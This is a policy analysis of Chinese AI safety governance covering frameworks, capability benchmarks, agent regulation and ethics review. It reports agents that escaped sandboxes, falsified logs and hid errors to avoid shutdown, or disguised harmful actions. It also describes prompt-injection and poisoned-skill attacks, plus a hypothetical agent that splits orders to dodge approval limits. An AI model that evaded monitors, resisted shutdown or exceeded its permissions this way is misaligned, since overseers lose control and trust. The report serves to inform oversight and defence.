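Wang's remarks are useful evidence because they were specific and because version 3.0 repeated the point about escaped sandboxes two weeks later. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson also cited the new framework the day after its release, when reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers. The approaching talks between Xi and President Trump gave China a diplomatic reason to show concern that autumn. Diplomacy can't be the whole explanation, though, because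 the framework has a domestic history. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. TC260 released both version 2.0 and version 3.0 at China's annual cybersecurity week.

### What the framework obliges anyone to do

The framework is voluntary, but version 3.0 assigns roles, worded as recommendations. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report republished on China National Radio's website, government departments should improve rules, standards and monitoring, while companies should build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal.

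Wen Yuheng argues that companies have reasons to follow the framework even though it is not mandatory. He calls it a measuring stick that regulators can use when they supervise a company, and adds that voluntary compliance may win customers' trust. The first reason is plausible in China, where officials have a good deal of discretion, but it is weaker than the pressure behind the chatbot test. A chatbot provider must file and report against known thresholds, while no comparable procedure makes a developer show that its model accepts a shutdown order.

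In a longer version of the interview, carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the television interviewer says that version 3.0 draws red lines by specifying prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models. Because the document is voluntary, these prohibitions are also only advice unless another law forbids the same conduct.

Officials involved in the framework differ on how much testing already takes place. Li Yangchun of the China Cyberspace Research Institute told state television that China had built a system combining companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said China still lacked, and urgently needed, regular professional testing of safety guardrails and tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. Both institutions helped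 draft version 3.0. Wang's account is more credible, since officials have little reason to exaggerate a gap in their own system.

After version 2.0, Geopolitechs explained this arrangement by suggesting that the CAC had grown cautious about new binding law after its generative AI rules, and that the annual framework let it keep its influence through TC260. On that reading, voluntary guidance is partly a substitute for regulation. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster.

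### Do its ideas become standards?

The usual example is the labelling of AI-generated content, on which standards took effect about a year after version 1.0. This timing is weak evidence that the framework caused the standards, because the deep synthesis rules of 2022 already required labels on some machine-made content and regulators would probably have wanted a technical standard anyway. Labelling also deals with deception, so its success is little help in predicting what will happen to ideas on weapons or loss of control.

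Risk grading is a better test, because it was new in version 2.0. Only ten days after that version was published, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard, as Sheehan and Singer report. But a call for drafters is only the first step. A year later, the grading principles were still in an appendix to the voluntary framework, and officials did not yet have a settled scale for testing companies.

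By the end of 2025, China's national AI security standards still did not cover the weapons risks that the framework had warned about. Version 1.0 mentioned biological and chemical weapons in September 2024, but TC260's national standard for chatbots, issued seven months later, required no test questions about them. AI Safety in China found that the country's first national standards on AI security, published in 2025, addressed current harms but not emerging frontier risks. Timing partly explains the omission, since drafts of these standards existed before the framework could have influenced them. That explanation doesn't apply to TC260's guide to handling AI incidents, which came out a week after version 2.0 and, according to AI Safety in China, doesn't explicitly address frontier risks either.

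For agents, some guidance and standards work came before version 3.0 of the framework. OhmyNews notes that China had already issued a guidance document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, and that version 3.0 then extended the subject to an agent's whole life cycle. TC260 had also published a 90-page study of agent risks, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes as mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks, with some measures that suggest concern about loss of control. According to Outlook India, work on a mandatory national standard for agent safety had also begun.

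The framework is therefore as much a guide to TC260's current work as a forecast of its next steps. Its ideas have advanced fastest where officials could build on an existing rule or where a product was already widely used. Agents are already widely used, so the mandatory standard is the most likely way for some of the framework's advice on loss of control to become law. Help with weapons has neither an existing rule nor a widely used product behind it, and regulating it would require a test that China's filing system doesn't yet have.

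## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Several Chinese organisations test models for dangerous capabilities outside the filing system. For example, they try to get a model to produce attack code or advice on making dangerous chemicals. No AI rule requires developers to take part, or to withhold a model that does badly in these tests. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, points to an interview on this with Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law. China does not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and relies mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government.

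State backing doesn't make a test compulsory. Two of the programmes below belong to bodies under MIIT, and companies can still ignore both.

| Test | Who runs it | Frontier risks covered | Compulsory? | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-launch content test | Providers or outside agencies | None required | Yes, for certain public services | Register of filed services |
| AI Safety Benchmark | CAICT, under MIIT | Cyber misuse; since 2026 also deception and loss of control, on paper | No | Mostly anonymous results |
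| Benchmark announced in July 2026 | Research centre under MIIT | None named | No | Call for partners |
| Red-line tests | Shanghai AI Lab | Seven areas | No | Research papers |
| Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | Concordia AI | Cyberattack, biology, chemistry, loss of control | No | Online platform and reports |

### CAICT's evaluations

Ding compared three Chinese safety evaluations in 2025 and thought the one run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) stood out for its regular updates. One reason is that CAICT works with the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body guided by MIIT, to get companies to participate. For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models, scheduled the tests for June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that expects a poor result can stay out, so the certificates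 will probably make the industry look safer than it is.

The first benchmark, in April 2024, was broad and in places surprisingly speculative. It included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The results published in 2025 covered only hallucination, in which a model invents facts, and the security of models that write computer code. All 15 models tested for hallucination invented facts more than 10% of the time. Code security has much more to do with frontier risk than hallucination does.

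CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. AI Safety in China gives the figures behind these ratings:

- When testers asked for code in ordinary language, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases the output could do real harm without any changes.
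- Against advanced prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
- When testers supplied code and asked for a malicious version, the models resisted in 53.7% of cases.
- Models that explained code in words also made errors, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse there.

This is the clearest case of a Chinese state-backed body testing for a frontier risk and publishing bad results about leading Chinese companies. The models were open-source, so CAICT could in principle have tested them even if their developers had refused to take part. But the percentages don't show how much the models added to what a non-expert could already find online. CAICT also mostly doesn't say which models produced which results, so customers can't easily avoid the two high-risk models, and their developers face little public pressure to fix them.

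Content control remains part of the programme. In a joint test with the technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. Officials who worry about forbidden speech now have a model's written reasoning to inspect as well as its answer.

### The 2026 benchmark

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The old version covered content, resistance to attack, and applications. CAICT added tests for specific settings such as energy, finance and transport, and for AI agents and the platforms that run them. It also added a frontier category covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China calls this the most comprehensive overhaul of the benchmark so far.

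The tests themselves have changed more slowly. Those that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new design. The ones Ding highlighted included tests of coding models, AI smartphones, model development platforms, and the use of agents to automate security work. None of these obviously tests whether a model deceives its evaluators or resists shutdown. The new category is therefore good evidence that CAICT considers frontier risk worth testing for, but much weaker evidence that it has done so.

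In CAICT's first results of 2026, agents that run on a user's own device rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is roughly what one would expect if developers have spent years preparing models for content tests.

### Why CAICT ranked loss of control below data leaks

In November 2025 CAICT published a long report on AI safety. Its four authors were affiliated with CAICT, the AI Industry Alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, so it is probably closer to official thinking than most think-tank papers. The report discussed frontier risks under two headings, "alignment resistance" and the development of self-awareness. It cited AI agents that had conversed in a non-human language as an example of the second, which seems a weak sign of self-awareness.

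The paper proposes ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Severe and likely harms that current systems already cause come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely and the technology is mature, although the harm is fairly small. Loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) gets medium-to-low priority. The harm would be very severe, but the paper describes it as unlikely in the near term and the technology as immature.

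This method has two problems. Maturity and likelihood overlap, since an immature technology is unlikely to cause harm soon, so the method in effect discounts future risks twice. It also gives too little weight to extreme severity. Suppose a data leak is certain and does one unit of harm, while a loss of control has a one in 1,000 chance and would do a million units. The loss of control has an expected harm of 1,000 units, yet a ranking by broad categories could still place it below the leak.

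Despite this ranking, CAICT called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, and it added the subject to its benchmark less than three months later. Its view may also have changed since then. By September 2026 TC260 was listing reported cases of models refusing to shut down, which make the risk harder to describe as remote.

The lack of any discussion of CBRN weapons is more puzzling. AI Safety in China found it surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the subject's importance. CAICT also observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, whereas Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. This description, from one of the main Chinese testers, supports the view that content control still dominated testing at the end of 2025.

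### The benchmark of July 2026

A second body under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build another safety benchmark. Chen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre considered existing frameworks inadequate and wanted a standard testing platform to help companies with compliance.

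The benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, or feeding a system many unusual inputs to see which ones make it fail. The stated aims are to curb hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

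None of this is specifically about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Work on jailbreaks would help against misuse, and "value alignment" could be stretched to include deception. But the centre also promised to cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's chatbot standard. The match could be a coincidence, but it seems more likely that the centre has adopted the TC260 list. If so, the benchmark will contain no frontier risks and will mainly help companies prepare for the test they already have to take.

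### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and others. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT.

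The association does not test models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main function was to represent China in international discussions, and that it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website was only in English. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

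The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a very different body, mostly in capacity and much less in legal power. It started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of frontier models that began in November 2023. Neither body can order a company to withdraw a model. AISI works in partnership with developers, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) states that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for them.

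China's CAC runs a compulsory pre-launch procedure, but the organisations that know most about dangerous capabilities have no part in enforcing it. Combining the procedure with those organisations' expertise would be a bigger change than giving CnAISDA a budget.

Some of CnAISDA's member institutions do run tests. Singer and colleagues report that these check for everything from outputs that might harm China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but that the quality of the testing is sometimes unclear. Zeng Yi, one of the scientists behind the association, also directs a separate institute for the city of Beijing that appears to evaluate Chinese models.

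How much CnAISDA reveals about Chinese policy depends on whether its leaders' motives or the government's matter more. Several of its leading figures seem sincerely worried about AI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would certainly eliminate humans if they did nothing. The association's launch document called for early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. But Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. That reading fits the association's design well, since the government did not fund testers, as it would have if it mainly wanted to know what Chinese models can do.

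### Shanghai AI Lab's red lines

The most detailed Chinese scheme for deciding when a model is too dangerous comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Their 2025 risk management framework covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without adequate control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems.

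Each area has a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can deploy it with routine monitoring. If the model is between the lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and restrict deployment. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. Unlike in the chatbot test, a single intolerable ability is enough to require suspension.

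When the laboratory first applied the scheme, it placed all the recent frontier models it tested in the green and yellow zones. Later tests raised more specific concerns. Newer reasoning models were much better at persuasion than earlier ones, and contaminating 1% to 5% of a model's training data was enough to make the model dishonest in unrelated areas. The laboratory has also begun to study agents that expand their own memory and tools.

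Its cyber tests show how quickly such results go out of date. In late 2025, researchers from the laboratory and two partner institutions tested seven frontier models in realistic computer networks. The models could exploit some simple flaws, but they did much worse in networks with several machines and never got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real-world attacks. Less than a year later, Wang Lihong warned about models that had escaped their sandboxes.

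The framework binds only those who choose to adopt it. As written, a red line that requires suspension is much stricter than anything in the filing procedure, but no regulator checks whether a developer has crossed one.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it presents as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It gives each model a capability score and a safety score, which measures how well the model's safeguards work. A Risk Index combines the two scores, and the main concern is a very capable model with weak safeguards.

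*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* gives the first results, for the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattack, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but hardly any safer. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk. Risk from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen rose early, and the paper reports a later fall for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks but not for loss of control.

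The biology results show why it is useful to score ability and refusals separately. Four models beat human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. But on one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20%. The chatbot standard would not detect this combination of high ability and weak refusals.

Concordia has published two updates in 2026, both listed by AI Safety in China. The first, on 29 May, covered the first quarter and found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This may be partly because developers can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more requests, which the pre-launch test already rewards, but refusals do little to stop a model from pursuing a task in ways its user didn't intend.

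In its second update, on 12 August, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, compared with increases of 17% to 50% in the first report, and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and part of the rise could come from the measurement if the new version changed the tests or how the index combines them. Such changes probably wouldn't explain all of it, given how much the models' abilities grew in the same period.

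The monitor has other limits too:

- It relies on established benchmarks, which developers can prepare for.
- Honesty is one of its indicators for loss of control. A dishonest model is a reasonable warning sign, but a model can answer a questionnaire honestly and still exceed its permissions when it works as an agent.
- It uses refusal rates, which mean little for open-weight models with removable safeguards.
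- Concordia can publish a bad score, but it has no power to make a developer respond.

Its independence is also partial. Concordia isn't grading its own models, a clear advantage over developers' self-assessments. But it wrote the red-line framework with Shanghai AI Lab, and it publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China, a main English-language source on Chinese testing. The post that introduced the platform doesn't mention a funder, so a reader can't tell from it whether anyone with a stake in the results pays for them. Coverage of the monitor in the People's Daily and a Xinhua newspaper suggests at least that the authorities don't object to the work.

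### Companies' promises and the route to a binding test

Some developers have also promised to test their own models. Zhipu signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed later. Signatories pledged to set thresholds at which a risk would trigger safety measures. By June 2025, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed the AI Industry Alliance's domestic commitments.

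Disclosure has improved somewhat. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compared leading developers in its *AI Safety Index Report* (2025). Its reviewers noted that Z.ai had begun to share more about how it assesses risks. They also judged that companies' evaluations in general, including those by Western companies, covered too few risks and had weak validity, and that outside reviews were far from independent. For now, developers largely decide for themselves how to respond to a worrying result, including whether to delay a release.

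If these voluntary tests become mandatory, it will most likely be through TC260. On 20 March 2026 the committee set up a working group dedicated to AI safety, which it had previously handled together with other new technologies such as quantum computing. The group drafts China's AI safety standards, and two of its leaders come from organisations that run the country's tests for dangerous capabilities. Zhou Bowen, the chair, directs Shanghai AI Lab, and Wei Kai, one of the vice-chairs, comes from CAICT.

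At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results. TC260's more modest priorities for 2026, published days later, include grading AI applications, safety guardrails, human-like companion services, data protection and agent safety, but no test of whether models can help with weapons.

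## Rules for AI agents

OpenClaw is probably part of the reason TC260 made agent safety one of its priorities for 2026. This open-source software, which spread quickly in China early that year, turns a language model into an agent that runs on a user's own computer or a rented cloud server, where it can open files and operate other programs. Officials first warned about OpenClaw in February. By the end of July they had approved a project for a mandatory national standard on agents, the closest any concern about loss of control has come to binding law in China.

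### The OpenClaw warnings

On 5 February 2026, MIIT's vulnerability database warned of "relatively high security risks" in some versions of OpenClaw. CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, followed in mid-March with a longer warning. AI Safety in China lists its four concerns:

- Hidden instructions in a web page can manipulate the agent into leaking data, an attack known as prompt injection.
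- The agent can misunderstand what its user wants.
- Plug-ins can be malicious.
- Attackers can exploit flaws that are already known.

A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", in which "lobster" means OpenClaw. The manual warned that the software could spread misinformation. It drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, so interest in the subject had clearly spread beyond specialists.

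Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that another national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities linked to OpenClaw between 14 and 28 April, ranging from access control errors to critical code issues. The count is hard to interpret because it partly depends on how many people were looking for flaws, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers used. China's computer virus centre also found many counterfeit "skill packages", add-ons that teach an agent a new task, containing Trojan viruses.

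Counterfeit skills are a serious threat. In an experiment described by AI Safety in China, researchers hid malicious code in a skill's helper scripts and put innocent-looking instructions in its documentation. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for cruder attempts. A filter that looks for forbidden or obviously malicious text would miss most attacks of this kind.

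The warnings soon led to guidance. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 issued a draft practice guide that covers an agent's deployment from installation to removal (MLex, *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*). The AI Industry Alliance began testing the cloud platforms that host OpenClaw. It had already persuaded 13 Chinese companies to sign commitments on agent safety in early February.

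Nearly all of these harms are familiar from ordinary cybersecurity. The exception is damage an agent does because it misunderstands its user, since this can happen without an attacker.

### The opinions of 8 May

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy document, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), which translates the text, calls this the first time China has systematically treated agents as a subject of governance in their own right.

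The three agencies name "loss of operational control" as a risk, at the end of a list that includes data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official gives it more prominence, mentioning only privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and behavioural loss of control, and attributing all three to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. Neither text defines the term, which could cover an agent that deletes the wrong folder as well as one that resists being stopped. Its appearance is therefore weak evidence that the agencies had agents that resist being stopped in mind.

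The opinions divide decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make by itself. The user should keep the right to know and the final say even over decisions the agent makes by itself. The agencies don't specify which decisions belong in each category, so it is still undecided whether an agent may pay a bill, email a customer or approve a loan. This matters because users gain little from an agent if they have to approve every step, but the right to overrule it afterwards is not much help once the money has gone.

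Regulation is to be stricter where the stakes are higher. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant regulators will decide what agents may be used for, and will apply filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer self-assessment by companies, reporting, and management by platforms. But office work is one of the main uses of OpenClaw-type agents, and an agent with access to a company's entire email and file system would fall under these lighter rules even though it could do serious damage.

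### Which parts bind

Press reports differ on what kind of document this is. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) mostly uses "guidelines". City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* uses "regulations", "rules" and "guidelines" in one short article. A Reuters report in The Standard (2026) refers to rules that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

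The word "guidelines" fits the text, which sets no penalties and no effective date. The agencies issued it as opinions, not by the signed order that the Legislation Law prescribes for departmental rules. The passage on improper behaviour, in a section on developing the technology, calls for tools that improve the ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from such behaviour. The Chinese sentence in the bilingual text published by Sinocism doesn't mention developers.

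| Subject | What the opinions call for | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting, blocking and recovering | Develop tools for this | No direct duty |
| Loss of operational control | Research security technology and guard against the risk | No direct duty |
| User's final decision | Ensure that users keep it and agents stay within their authorisation | A stated principle without a penalty |
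| Sensitive sectors | Filing, testing and recalls, in accordance with laws and standards | Binding where another law or rule imposes them |
| Healthcare, transport, media and public security | Support for mandatory standards | Binding once such standards take effect |
| Office work and entertainment | Self-assessment, reporting and self-regulation | Mostly voluntary |

The opinions still matter to companies because they direct the work of officials. A firm that sells medical agents can reasonably expect a filing requirement and would be unwise to wait for one before testing its product. Existing laws already apply to agents, as the law firm Reed Smith points out to multinationals operating in China.

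Some accounts describe the opinions as stricter than they are. City News Service reports a strict ban on algorithms that cause addiction, but the opinions only ask for safeguards against addiction and emotional dependence among minors and the elderly. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms do contain such a ban. Nair (2026), in *China activates world’s first national AI agent governance framework*, claims that the opinions became binding on 15 July, but that is when the separate measures on AI companions took effect. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) more accurately describes them as "high-level opinions" that prepare the ground for regulation.

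### The adoption targets

City News Service also says the May opinions set a target of 70% adoption of agents by 2027. That figure isn't in the May text, though the CAC official quotes it in the Q&A. It comes from the State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025, which set a goal of more than 70% adoption of "intelligent terminals", agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The error is fairly minor in practice, since the agencies wrote the May opinions to carry out the State Council's policy.

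The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that there is no guidance on how to measure adoption. Even so, a ministry that has a deadline for deployment but not for safety will find it easier to show progress on deployment. The May opinions also promote 19 areas of use, including power dispatching, medical diagnosis, credit approval and the courts. Several of these are among the sectors where a mistake would do the most harm. Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", which seems right.

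### Identity codes for agents

The next documents were technical. On 26 June 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation released GB/Z 185-2026, China's first national standards for connecting agents to one another. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, counts seven parts, which cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and use tools. Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, counts eight documents but names the same seven subjects.

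The prefix GB/Z marks them as guiding technical documents, which are voluntary. The China Electronics Standardization Institute led the drafting, which involved more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University. The aims are partly commercial. According to Cao, state television emphasised that common components would cut development costs and bring products to market sooner.

The identity code standards are the most likely to become mandatory. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that the state's standardisation authority plans to make them mandatory after pilot organisations have tested them and given enough feedback. Standards for auditing agents and for trade between agents are to follow, but it is unclear whether those will be mandatory.

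A code helps investigators find out whose agent did something, and could let a platform refuse unregistered agents. It does not make an agent behave well. It would be least useful in the worst cases. A criminal running modified open-source software on a private server has good reason not to register it, and an agent that has escaped its operator's control may be using someone else's credentials.

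### From registration to retirement

The codes deal mainly with the start of an agent's life cycle, while the voluntary appendix on agents in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers all of it. The law scholar Wen Yuheng argues in *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026) that the framework's separate treatment of agents and robots signals "a structural shift in AI governance".

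The other 2026 documents on agents show what managing that cycle could involve. Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to buy timber and screws.

**Registration.** The company gives the agent an identity code and describes what it can do, so that suppliers' agents can find it and check whom it represents. The May opinions propose registration platforms that would also hold information about an agent's developer, deployment and certificates.

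Only the purchasing manager may accept a new supplier, the agent needs approval for any order above 50,000 yuan, and it may reorder screws by itself. These permissions follow the three kinds of decision in the May opinions, but the company has to choose the limits.

**Operation.** The agent compares offers and stores summaries of confidential price lists. SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026) describes a proposed TC260 standard that would require these summaries to have the same protection as the original lists. If the buyer were a power station, the proposal would also require two people to verify certain high-risk actions where necessary. TC260 has also drafted security requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026) gives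 the dates of the public consultation on this draft as 29 July to 12 August.

For example, a supplier's web page might contain hidden text that instructs the agent to order ten times as much timber. Monitoring software detects the unusual quantity and blocks the payment. An employee then suspends the agent, cancels the order and restores the purchasing records. This is roughly what "blocking" and "recovery" mean in the May opinions.

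**Retirement.** The company uninstalls the agent, a step in TC260's draft guide on OpenClaw. It should also delete the agent's stored data and cancel its code and payment credentials. Otherwise someone could find the credentials and make purchases in the company's name.

The incident becomes harder to handle if nobody has attacked the agent. Suppose the company has told the agent never to let the factory run out of timber, and the agent splits a 200,000 yuan order into five orders of 40,000 yuan so that none needs approval. Each order is within the agent's permissions, so a check on single payments would find nothing wrong. The company would need a rule on total spending, or a person who reviews the orders together.

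### The planned mandatory standard

The official basis for the mandatory standard is the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). This notice plans 29 new or revised mandatory standards and lists "Basic security requirements for agent applications" first. It instructs ministries and technical committees to organise the drafting, consult widely and strictly follow the schedule. TC260 is the most likely drafter, given its other work on agents.

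The title refers to agent applications, so the standard will probably cover products in use more than models in a laboratory. The Chinese title uses *anquan*, which can mean either "security" or "safety". Until the text appears, the title could fit anything from rules on passwords and software updates to a test of whether an agent accepts a shutdown order.

The project had already been approved by 30 July, when MLex published *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). In mid-September, Reuters reported that drafting had begun but didn't mention a published draft. It is unconfirmed whether one had been published by December 2026.

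Reuters also quotes Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, as saying that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. Concordia belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, so Tse is well placed to know, but the organisation also has some interest in presenting the project as a landmark.

The claim holds only in a narrow form. A mandatory national standard written for agents does seem to be new, provided that China finishes it before any other country does. China already has a standard on the subject, the China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), but it isn't mandatory. Singapore also has government guidance on agents, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and published version 1.5 in May. The United States has chosen to support industry-led standards, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches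 AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Broader laws such as the EU's AI Act can apply to agents in high-risk settings but aren't specifically about agents.

### How much of this concerns loss of control

Most of the work on rules for AI agents concerns cybersecurity. TC260's 90-page report on agents, which emphasises near-term problems, illustrates the balance. According to AI Safety in China, the report identifies 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and action, including unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help guard against loss of control. TC260 proposes eight new standards in the report and prioritises six of them for the next one to two years, beginning with a general security framework. The others include standards for testing and evaluation,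 and for security when several agents work together.

Narrow permissions, activity logs and a way to halt an agent are useful whether the threat comes from a hacker or from the agent itself. But cybersecurity usually assumes that a system works as its owner intends until somebody compromises it, and Chinese research gives reason to doubt this for agents. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten frontier models in situations where only a malicious action would complete the task. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some agents falsified logs and hid errors to avoid being shut down.

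These were artificial dilemmas, so the rates don't predict how often a purchasing agent would misbehave. But they show why logs are weaker protection than they seem if the agent can edit them. In related work, a group at Fudan University found that weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones learned to disguise what they were doing.

Incident recovery has a similar weakness. Researchers at Tianjin University built a system that detects an incident, guides the agent through containing and repairing the damage, and writes new rules to prevent a repeat. It succeeded more than 90% of the time in tests on several kinds of agent. But it works through the agent's own tools, so it is better suited to agents that make mistakes than to agents that hide what they are doing.

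According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think American worries about runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, whereas operators can restrict an agent's computing power, credit and access, and can shut the system down. This is a fair answer for most agents now in use, and it explains why the May opinions emphasize permissions so heavily. But it assumes that the restrictions hold. Reuters reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox in which the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. A mandatory standard that only required operators to set limits would not address this problem. The drafters would also have to require tests of whether an agent stays within its limits when breaking them would help it finish the task.

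## Ethics review of AI research and development

Ethics review can start before a product is released, because a research team needs approval before it begins certain AI projects. By contrast, the 2023 generative AI measures exempt models that a developer keeps in-house, and the planned agent standard will probably cover products in use. MIIT and nine other bodies, including the CAC, issued the current ethics review rules as trial measures on 20 March 2026, effective that day, and published them in early April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates all 37 articles.

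The measures cover AI research and development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They apply whether or not the developer offers a product to the public.

Much of this dates from September 2023, when the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies, including a committee of the Central Military Commission, adopted ethics review rules for all of science. The rules, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), already required some AI developers to set up ethics committees and required outside experts to review three kinds of AI project. They took effect on 1 December 2023, less than four months after the generative AI measures, so Chinese AI regulation included a procedure aimed largely at harms other than those from content almost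 from the start. In *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), industry expert Wei Yiming calls the 2026 measures an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing system, which seems about right.

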